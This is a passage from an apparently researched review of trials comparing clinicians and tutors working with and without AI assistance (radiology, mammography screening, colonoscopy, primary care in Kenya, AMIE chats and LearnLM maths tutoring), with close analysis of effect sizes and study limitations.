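If doctors often keep a wrong answer when the AI offers a right one, how much weight do they give the AI in general? Radiology is a good place to measure this because the software's predictions and the radiologist's judgments can both be expressed as probabilities. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had professional radiologists read archived chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and report how likely they thought various diseases were. The predictions did not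 improve the radiologists' performance on average, according to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026).

The experiment found what economists call automation neglect, which means giving the AI's prediction too little weight. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose the AI's output is L times as likely if the patient has the disease as if she doesn't. A radiologist who gives it weight b ends up with

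odds after = odds before × L^b

If the AI's evidence is independent of her own, the correct weight on it is b = 1. At b = 0 she ignores the AI, and at values between 0 and 1 she gives its evidence too little weight, which is neglect.

For example, if she thinks there's a 20% chance of pneumonia (odds of 0.25) and the AI's output has L = 6, giving the output full weight raises her odds to 1.5 and her probability to 60%, while half weight raises them only to 0.61 and 38%. If she diagnoses pneumonia whenever it's more likely than not, the AI's evidence should change her decision, but at half weight it doesn't.

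Neglect alone can't explain an average gain of zero. A radiologist who gives good, independent advice half the weight it deserves should still do somewhat better than one who gets no advice, so the predictions must have made some readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake that could do this. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the double counting in Amin and colleagues' model. A radiologist can make both mistakes, giving the AI too little weight where its prediction reflects something she missed and too much where it repeats what she has already taken into account.

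Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from archived images, and better training or a different display might change it. But it suggests that telling doctors to trust AI less, or more, will not fix the problem, because the right amount of trust varies from case to case.

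Skitka's students, by contrast, followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions they received, but they were busy steering and had no expertise to set against the aid's. A radiologist reads X-rays for a living and has already formed an opinion about the one in front of her. People seem to defer more when they're busy or unsure of themselves and less when they have a view of their own, although no single experiment here tests this directly.

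### Rare diseases, with all three arms

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, tested all three arms on the same 1,287 cases, of which 371 were rare diseases. RareLens runs each case through several language models and uses a trained program to combine their answers. The 23 physicians worked both with and without it but never saw the same case twice. When they had RareLens, they formed their own impression first, could then look at its output if they wanted, and made the final decision.

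The test followed each patient through five steps. Success with a rare disease required flagging the patient as high risk at the first visit, including the right diagnosis among the first five candidates, ranking it first once test results arrived, proposing a suitable treatment, and getting at least one part of the prognosis right. A mistake at any step ended the case. Of the 371 patients with rare diseases, RareLens alone completed 21.3% of cases (about 79), physicians with RareLens completed 10.0% (about 37), and unaided physicians completed 0.8% (about 3).

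Most of the unaided physicians' failures came early. They flagged only 37% of the rare cases at the first visit, compared with 57% for physicians with RareLens and 78% for RareLens alone. After the first attempt at a diagnosis, unaided physicians had got every step right so far in 7% of the rare cases, assisted physicians in 32% and RareLens in 52%. The final percentages for unaided physicians are so low partly because completing a case took five correct steps in a row. Somebody who got each step right 60% of the time would complete only 8% of cases.

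Chen and colleagues also report how often assistance changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. At the first visit, the assisted physician was right in 49.8% of the cases that the unaided physician got wrong, and wrong in 7.3% of those that the unaided physician got right. But these were two different physicians, and two unaided physicians would also disagree on many cases, so some of these improvements would have happened without RareLens. The figures also aren't correction and false-correction rates, because they don't account for whether the AI was right.

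In the four studies with all three kinds of score, the scores fall in a similar order. The studies use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study | What the score measures | Physician without AI | Physician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
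| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | All five steps right | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

In the kidney and rare-disease studies, physicians with AI closed about half of the gap between unaided physicians and AI alone. None of the four studies found synergy, though in the study by Everett and colleagues the difference between physicians with AI and AI alone was not statistically significant. This agrees with the pooled finding that human-AI combinations tend to perform worse than AI alone when AI outperforms humans.

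The design of the assistance may matter here. Physicians with RareLens had already committed to a first impression and could choose not to look at the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that anchoring on that impression, or a dislike of advice from software, held the physicians back, but they measured neither. With g-AMIE, a physician opens a finished AI draft and starts from the AI's answer. Her edits can still lower its quality, but if she does nothing the answer stays as it was, whereas a physician who ignores RareLens gets no benefit from it.

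### Disease frequency, workload and consequences

Rare diseases made up 29% of the cases in the RareLens comparison, but Chen and colleagues put their frequency in the population at 3.5% to 5.9%. Warnings are right much less often when fewer patients have a rare disease. In an earlier test in which 27% of cases were rare, the screening part of RareLens caught 77.8% of them and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others, so 82% of its warnings were right. At the same rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 50 had a rare disease, it would correctly flag 39 and wrongly flag about 62, so only 39% of its warnings would be right. A physician who learned to trust the warnings in the experiment would trust them too much in the clinic, and one who learned to dismiss them in the clinic might dismiss the correct warnings too.

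The g-AMIE cases weren't typical of a clinic's patients either. Half involved conditions that physician assistants aren't expected to handle independently under UK guidance, and the researchers chose cases partly by how well physicians or AMIE had done on those conditions before. A clinic therefore can't infer from the 81.7% accuracy on these cases how often the AI would be wrong with its own patients.

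Study sessions also hardly reproduce a clinic's workload. The g-AMIE reviewers found it tiring to read and edit the long notes even in a study, with no patients waiting. If a clinic used the 40% time saving to give each physician more cases to review, she might read the fortieth note of the day less carefully than the first. An hour with six vignettes also gives a physician little chance to learn which of the AI's answers she can rely on. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a live rollout over more than 100,000 scans and found that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the blood clots the AI flagged in the lungs, but only 12% by the second year.

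An actor playing a patient isn't harmed when a doctor misses a heart attack. The g-AMIE reviewers had instructions to behave as if they were responsible for the patient, but they might have been more cautious if a wrong decision could have hurt someone or lost them their licence. Studies that use vignettes or archived scans also end at the decision, so they can't show whether a better diagnosis would have helped the patient.

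## Trials and field studies with real patients

A trial in a clinic can follow patients after the doctor's decision, but it usually needs far more people than a simulation, because most patients do well whatever the doctor decides.

### MASAI: replacing the second radiologist

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over most of the second readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI.

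In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On examinations that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read these images first without the marks and then with them, but they knew the score from the start, so even their first reading wasn't independent of the AI. The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

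The AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself, but it determined how many readers examined her mammogram. A woman whose cancer got a low score had one reader instead of two. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening scored 10, so perhaps one in ten would have gone to a single reader.

Among the first 80,033 women, AI support cut the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant at that point. They needlessly recalled 1.5% of women in both groups. Sánchez reports that in the whole trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, a statistically significant increase of 29%, and workload fell by 44.2%.

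The control group had no AI, but a second radiologist checked the first one's work, so it doesn't show how a radiologist working alone would have done. One working alone would probably have found fewer cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, which suggests that a single radiologist in this programme would have found about 4.6 per 1,000. The trial also had no AI-alone arm, so nobody knows how many of the extra cancers the software would have found by itself, or how many healthy women it would have recalled.

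The trial also doesn't show that one radiologist with AI finds as many cancers as two without it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography screening*, Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at Cambridge, drew roughly that conclusion from the early results. But two radiologists still read the highest-scoring tenth of examinations. If the earlier studies are a guide, that tenth contained nearly nine in ten of the cancers detected with AI support, so the AI mostly removed the second reading from examinations with few cancers to find.

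### Interval cancers and the non-inferiority margin

Finding more cancers at screening is only an improvement in task accuracy. MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some of these grow after the scan, but 20% to 30% show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram when somebody reviews it. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so catching them at screening is probably more valuable than finding extra cancers of an average kind.

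There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (roughly 93 women), a rate ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Given the work the AI would save, the researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so AI support passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

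The result makes it unlikely that dropping most second readings raised interval cancers by more than a fifth, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduced them. If the two methods had the same interval cancer rate, 41% of trials like this one would show a difference at least this large. The introduction to Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026) nevertheless calls the decrease significant, and an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. A reduction of that size would be clinically relevant if it were real, but the result is also compatible with no reduction.

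Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.031). This is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds, because sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If AI support had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. So roughly two thirds of the increase comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would ever have made the women ill.

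### What happened to the extra cancers

With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the remaining 1.2 may be cancers that a later screening would have caught, and finding them sooner could make treatment easier or more effective. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and women with those had treatment they didn't need.

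In the first 80,033 women, AI support found 41 more cancers than double reading did. Of these, 22 were in situ, meaning they hadn't grown into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports, however, that most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests real benefit. This is reassuring but not decisive, because a small invasive cancer can also grow so slowly that it never harms an elderly woman.

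The interval cancers offer some indirect support for the optimistic view. With AI support, fewer were invasive (75 versus 89), fewer were at least stage T2, roughly meaning larger than 2 cm (38 versus 48), and fewer were of types that tend to have a worse outlook (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively, without claiming statistical significance.

A second round of screening would provide better evidence. If the AI mostly finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers than the other group at the next round, whereas if it mostly finds harmless cancers, the numbers should be similar. Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis, two of the US radiologists Hall interviewed, caution that the trial covers only one round. Even a second round wouldn't show whether fewer women die of breast cancer, which Sánchez notes MASAI wasn't designed to measure.

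Critics also question whether the result applies elsewhere. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Berg replies that the software has done well on varied populations and equipment elsewhere. This addresses the concern about the software better than the concern about experience, since less experienced radiologists may be more inclined to accept a low score on a suspicious scan.

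Amy Patel, the third radiologist, points out that mammograms in the United States normally have a single reader. An American clinic would have no second reading to drop, so it would pay for the software without getting the labour savings that make it attractive in Sweden. The clinic might find more cancers with the software, because one reader misses more than two do. But unless it added a second radiologist for the riskiest scans, it would be using a procedure that MASAI didn't test.

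### PRAIM

PRAIM studied AI support in ordinary use among more than 460,000 women in Germany's national screening programme. Germany also has two radiologists read each examination, and PRAIM counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of them used the software. The software labelled many examinations as normal. It also served as a safety net, prompting a radiologist to look again if she had judged an examination normal but the software had flagged it as suspicious.

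Radiologists found about 18% more cancers in the AI-supported examinations, without recalling more women. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's position paper cites similar gains of 17% and 18% from non-randomised studies.

PRAIM wasn't randomised, however. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, and that choice could have depended on the radiologist, the clinic or the mammogram. If keener radiologists used it more, they would have found some of the extra cancers without the software. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but others could remain. MASAI is stronger evidence on whether AI support causes radiologists to find more cancers. PRAIM is useful mainly because it suggests that a similar gain is possible across many clinics using the tool in their normal work. PRAIM's first published results didn't include interval cancers.

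### Polyps in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would eventually turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and marks possible growths on the screen in real time. The marks are advice, since the doctor decides which ones to examine. She has to decide quickly, but a false mark usually leads only to a second look.

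In a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients, which Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI software and 40.4% without it. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in 1,058 patients, with an increase from 20.3% to 29.1%. These are large gains in task accuracy, and both trials come close to comparing supervised AI with an unaided human. However, the doctors knew whether the software was running, so part of the gain could come from looking more carefully when it was.

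It is less certain how much cancer this prevents, because neither trial counted later cancers or deaths. In Repici's trial the gain was mostly in small adenomas. The share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Small adenomas are less likely than large ones to become cancerous, and removing them takes time and occasionally causes bleeding. A patient with more adenomas may also need another colonoscopy sooner.

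There is still a fair argument that the software prevents some cancers. In observational studies, patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so health services use adenoma detection to measure quality. But a doctor who finds more adenomas unaided probably also cleans and inspects the bowel more thoroughly, and software that marks small growths might not give patients the same advantage. Testing directly whether the software prevents cancer would take many thousands of patients and perhaps ten years. A separate problem is how doctors perform without the software once they are used to it.

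Sánchez also mentions a rare prospective trial of AI alone, in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and no specialist checked its results. The software correctly identified 87.2% of people with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, meeting the targets agreed with the FDA. The trial compared the software's results with a reference diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether a supervising specialist would have improved these figures.

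### AI Consult in Kenya

Two studies of the same tool in the same group of clinics show that improving clinicians' decisions may not produce a measurable improvement in patients. Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years and aren't physicians. Its tool, AI Consult, is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and is meant to catch errors. It reads the medical record while the clinical officer is filling it in and displays a green, yellow or red signal. She can ignore a yellow signal. A red one opens a window she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to follow the advice.

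*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians checked the records for errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a 2026 cluster-randomised trial that randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group they were in. A panel of physicians then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

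| | 2025 quality-improvement study | 2026 randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 39,849 | 9,691 |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Diagnosis in the record | 16% fewer errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI |
| Treatment in the record | 13% fewer errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high with AI |
| How patients did, with AI against without | 3.8% against 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% against 2.0% with treatment failure |

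Neither difference in the last row was statistically significant.

Staff of Penda and OpenAI, who had an interest in the result, wrote most of the 2025 study. The 2026 trial had more independent researchers, and the Gates Foundation paid for it, though two of its investigators hold stock options in Penda and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits. Both studies found that recorded decisions improved, which makes it less likely that the first result was just wishful thinking.

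However, both studies judged diagnosis and treatment from the written record, and the tool also prompts people to write better records. For example, Penda set it to give a red alert for missing vital signs. A clinical officer who had taken a patient's temperature but hadn't recorded it would then write it down, and her care would look better on paper without having changed. Better records probably don't explain all of the improvement, because clinicians with the tool in the 2025 study also chose fewer inappropriate drugs and made fewer wrong main diagnoses. But the 2026 trial found no detectable improvement on some narrower measures, such as whether clinical officers with AI Consult treated fever correctly with antibiotics or started treating newly diagnosed high blood pressure, although both of these comparisons involved few patients.

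### Raw and adjusted treatment failures

In the 2026 trial, there were 102 treatment failures among 4,693 patients with AI Consult and 94 among 4,654 without it. The unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects if some clinics have more failures than others and the two groups are spread unevenly across them. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients without AI and 3% with it at one clinic, and for 1% and 0.8% at another, so that results are better with AI at both. If 3,000 of the 4,000 patients with AI attend the first clinic, but only 1,000 of the 4,000 without AI do, there will be 98 failures with AI and 70 without, because most of the AI patients went to the clinic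 where failures were more common. Adjustment removes this distortion by comparing patients within each clinic.

The real groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinical officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The groups were uneven because the trial randomised clinical officers rather than patients, and officers worked at different clinics and saw different numbers of people. The clinic-level estimates also fit the explanation, since they favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

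Adjusting for the clinical officer matters for a similar reason. An officer who sees hundreds of patients and has an unusually high failure rate can make up much of the raw total, but the adjusted analysis accounts for the fact that all those failures came from one person.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, and Agweyu and colleagues treated it as the main result. It is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. With only 196 failures in total, small changes at a few clinics could move the estimate considerably, so it is too uncertain to support the conclusion that the tool probably works but narrowly missed significance.

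### Whether the trial could have found a modest benefit

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That would be an unusually large effect for advice software, and the trial gives good reason to doubt it. But the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. If the software truly reduced failures by 23%, the trial would have produced a significant result only about a quarter of the time, under its own assumption about how similar one officer's patients are to each other. A trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

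The 2025 study suggests the real effect may be smaller still. About 7 in 100 patients avoided a treatment error because their clinician used the tool (one in every 13.9). Since this was a 13% reduction, reviewers must have found treatment errors in around 55% of the visits without AI. But only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure within two weeks, so most of what reviewers called errors did no harm that showed up in that time.

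Even on the generous assumption that every treatment failure came from a treatment error and that the tool prevented 13% of them, failures would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that difference would take around 130,000 patients. The trial recorded just 33 deaths or hospital admissions, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that measuring an effect on these would take more than 100,000 patients.

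Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic have conditions that get better on their own, so even a real improvement in diagnosis changes the outcome for few of them.

The tool may also have benefits that take longer than 14 days to appear. If it leads a clinical officer to diagnose high blood pressure, the patient might avoid a stroke ten years later, a benefit the trial would miss. But new diagnoses of high blood pressure were slightly less common with AI Consult (4.7% of eligible patients, against 5.5% without it), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is little sign of a large hidden benefit of this kind.

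The trial did find one small saving. Patients whose clinical officers had the tool spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, while running the language model cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

The panel in the 2026 trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and most of the rest neutral. But clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

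Of the 805 decisions to follow the advice only partly or not at all, at most 284 were justified, and only 89 were if the panel approved every decision to follow it fully. By the panel's standard, clinical officers would usually have done better to accept a red alert automatically. This is the opposite of automation bias. Doctors in the kidney trial made a similar error, often keeping a wrong answer after seeing GPT-5's right one, whereas students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the wrong instructions.

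However, the panel's standard may be too demanding, because advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being necessary. An alert might recommend a test that is reasonable in principle but that the patient can't afford, or one that seems pointless to someone who can see the patient. The panel worked from records and may not have known about such circumstances. Following part of the advice could also be enough, for example if the officer removed a dangerous drug but ignored a suggestion about the notes.

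Even with these allowances, the alerts suggest that clinicians missed some of the possible benefit by not acting on the advice. In the 2025 study, the difference between the groups grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The share of visits that first produced a red signal also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, so they seem to have learned to avoid some of the problems it flagged. Part of the fall may have come from clinicians learning what to write down to avoid an interruption.

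### AMIE with a physician watching live

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, the Google chatbot whose g-AMIE version interviewed actors, with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients described their problem to AMIE by text. AMIE asked questions and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the physician. The g-AMIE version was not allowed to share such suggestions with patients.

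A different physician watched each chat live through a shared screen. She had to stop it if somebody was in danger, if the AI was seriously distressing the patient, if she saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. In Baum and Laux's terms, she was a switch, because AMIE's messages reached the patient unless she intervened. Afterwards she spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes she had noticed.

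The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 chats, but they made remarks to the patient three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

The absence of stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100, which would be far too high for a service with thousands of patients. The study also excluded people who needed emergency care, had mental health complaints or were known to be pregnant. Participants had to use a computer and speak English, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. The count of stops shows that the supervisor rarely needed to change anything during these 100 chats, but not what AMIE would have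 done without a supervisor.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases that could be analysed, and its first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because physicians received the list before the appointment and no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 cases. If a physician adopted one of AMIE's suggestions and the patient then recovered, the suggestion would count as correct even if it was wrong. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the cases without a confirming test, but it was also high in the 46 cases with one.

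Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's and the physicians' diagnoses about equally, but found the physicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. This is roughly a comparison of AI alone with physicians who have AI advice. However, the physicians could also examine the patient or order tests, which AMIE couldn't, and in 16 of the 60 questionnaires they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's summary or transcript beforehand. The study had no comparison group of patients who skipped the chat, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's diagnosis or treatment.

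The supervision was also about as intensive as possible, with one physician giving her whole attention to one chat. A clinic that wanted to save physicians' time would have to let each one watch several chats at once or read them later. If only three chats in 100 need a remark, a physician watching six at a time might well miss one that does.

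## Trials of supervised AI tutoring

Tutors who supervised an AI model in UK maths lessons changed about one in four of its drafts, whereas the physicians who watched AMIE's chats rarely had to step in. The tutoring platform recorded every change and how the pupil did afterwards.

### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools, who used the online platform Eedi during lessons in May and June 2025. Eedi's maths questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option matches a known misconception. Pupils who got the first question of a short unit wrong received help with it.

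The trial randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to chats. It then randomly assigned each chat to a tutor working alone or to a tutor reviewing drafts by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The same 17 tutors handled both kinds of chat, and ten of them had taught for more than ten years. LearnLM's instructions were to ask short Socratic questions, which lead pupils to find their own mistakes, and not to give away the answer. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but their screens looked the same in both kinds of chat.

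After getting help, the pupil tried the same question again. If she got it wrong, she had two tries at a similar question. The researchers counted her misconception as resolved if any of these attempts was correct. They also checked whether she correctly answered the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic.

| Success rate (95% credible interval) | Supervised AI | Human tutor | Written hint |
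|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt at the same question | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) |
| Misconception resolved | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) |
| First question of the next unit | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) |

Live chats clearly corrected mistakes better than hints did, but the second attempt measures performance rather than learning. The test for resolving a misconception was also easy, since a pupil who guessed every time would have passed it two times in three. Both kinds of chat scored above 90% on these two measures, which left little room for a difference between them.

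The trial's closest measure of learning was whether pupils correctly answered the first question of the next unit. Pupils who had needed no help with the previous unit did so 69.0% of the time, and those who had been helped by supervised AI did nearly as well.

### The 5.5-point advantage on new topics

Eedi said in a press release that the AI had doubled the human tutor's impact on this last measure. Supervised AI beat hints by about 10 percentage points, and human tutors beat them by about 4.5. But the interval for the human tutors' advantage runs from −0.7 to +9.7, so the ratio between the two advantages is very uncertain.

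Supervised AI did 5.5 points better than human tutors (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers put the probability that it was better at 93.6%. The result is promising for a small exploratory trial, but it is also consistent with no difference or a small loss. Google built the model, Eedi runs the platform, and their staff wrote the paper. In *Launched*, a later post about its next trial, Eedi calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions", which seems fair.

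Dropout may also have inflated the result, because the researchers counted only pupils who started the next unit on the same day. Pupils did so after 75% of chats with a human tutor but only 70% of supervised chats. If those who dropped out after supervised chats were mostly struggling, supervised tutoring would look more effective than it was. If all the extra dropouts would have got the next question wrong, the unadjusted advantage would shrink from about 5 points to about 1. That worst case is unlikely, though, and the difference in dropout could easily be chance.

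Supervised chats also tended to be longer, as Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, says in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). Some of the gain may come from the extra time with each pupil, which a human tutor could also provide if she had fewer pupils waiting. In a small simulation after the trial, with tutors playing the pupils, supervised chats took an average of 5.1 minutes, compared with 3.9 for ordinary ones. Tutors with LearnLM could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, so they completed about 41 an hour, compared with 35 without it. If that holds in real classrooms, AI drafts would let a school give each pupil more time without hiring more tutors, which would be useful even if the drafts were no better than a tutor's own messages.

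One bias probably worked against the AI. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these methods in the chats they wrote themselves, the two kinds of chat became more alike.

The comparison with hints has a different weakness. Pupils who cancelled a chat before the first message arrived got a hint instead, and the researchers counted these chats as hint cases. If pupils who cancel are in a hurry or care little about the question, this makes hints look less effective than they are.

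### What the supervisors changed

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. No pupil in the trial used the AI without a tutor's supervision, so the trial doesn't support the conclusion that Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* draws from it, that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

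The approval rate per message also understates the tutors' role. A typical supervised chat had about eight turns, so at this rate a pupil would see about two edited messages per chat. If edits were spread randomly across messages, around nine in ten chats would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because a difficult chat is likely to need several edits, but most pupils probably still received some of the tutor's own words.

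An edit also affects the rest of the conversation. If the tutor replaces a hard question with an easier one, the pupil answers the easier one, and LearnLM drafts its next message in response to that answer. Even the drafts that tutors approved may therefore differ from what LearnLM would have written unsupervised, so researchers can't use the log to reconstruct how it would have performed.

Tutors corrected all five drafts that were found to contain factual errors. One gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, another had Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence, and the other three misstated the question or the pupil's answer. The true correction rate may have been below 100%, because the search for errors seems to have covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, although the paper describes an audit of all the drafts. Such a search would miss any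 error that a tutor approved, as a tutor affected by automation bias would. The 0.1% error rate in the headlines is therefore best read as a minimum.

Correcting the known errors can't have made much difference to learning, because there were five in roughly 470 chats. Even if each one would have led a pupil to get the next question wrong, correcting them all would have raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

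Most of the edits did something else:

- 44.3% changed the pacing, usually to let a pupil move on once she had the right answer.
- 33.6% made a message clearer or fitted it better to the question.
- 19.5% changed the tone, for example by making a message sound less fake.

### Whether pacing could matter more than accuracy

There was nearly one pacing edit per chat, so these edits had many more chances to affect learning than the five corrections did, but it is less obvious that the pacing edits helped.

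In one chat the pupil had found the right answer, and LearnLM drafted a question about why it was right. The tutor replaced the question with the explanation. That got the pupil back to her lesson sooner, but she lost the chance to work out the reason for herself. Schmidt and Bjork's argument about training suggests that such help could leave her worse off later.

Mr Barton Maths' podcast summary *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind* suggests that LearnLM did better on new topics because it kept asking questions, whereas tutors pressed for time cut the pupil's thinking short. If this is right, the pacing edits removed some of what made the AI useful, and LearnLM alone might have scored above 66.2%.

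But the tutors had a reasonable case for these edits. One said in an interview that pupils often got frustrated and lost all interest in the question. A pupil who has stopped reading won't learn from a good question, and if she comes to dislike the chats, she may cancel the next one.

A Cambridge experiment suggests what pupils experience when nobody adjusts the pace. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes how 149 students aged 16 to 18 worked on very hard maths problems with a human tutor, the AI tutor Khanmigo Lite or a search engine. Like LearnLM, Khanmigo Lite guides students instead of giving them answers, but no tutor supervised it. Students with the AI said they pushed themselves harder than those with a human tutor. They were also more likely to feel stressed afterwards (19.2% compared with 5.8%), and it was mainly the students with a human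 tutor who came to find the problems easier. This fits what the Eedi tutors said about frustration. But the experiment was a single session at one college, and effort and stress are not measures of learning. Some of the extra effort may even have been useful.

So the tutors' edits could plausibly have raised or lowered the 66.2%, and the trial can't show which. To find out without leaving pupils entirely unsupervised, a platform could randomly send either the draft or the edited version whenever a tutor wanted to change only the draft's pace or tone. Every correction of an error would still go through. Comparing the pupils' later answers would show whether such edits help.

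### Tutor CoPilot

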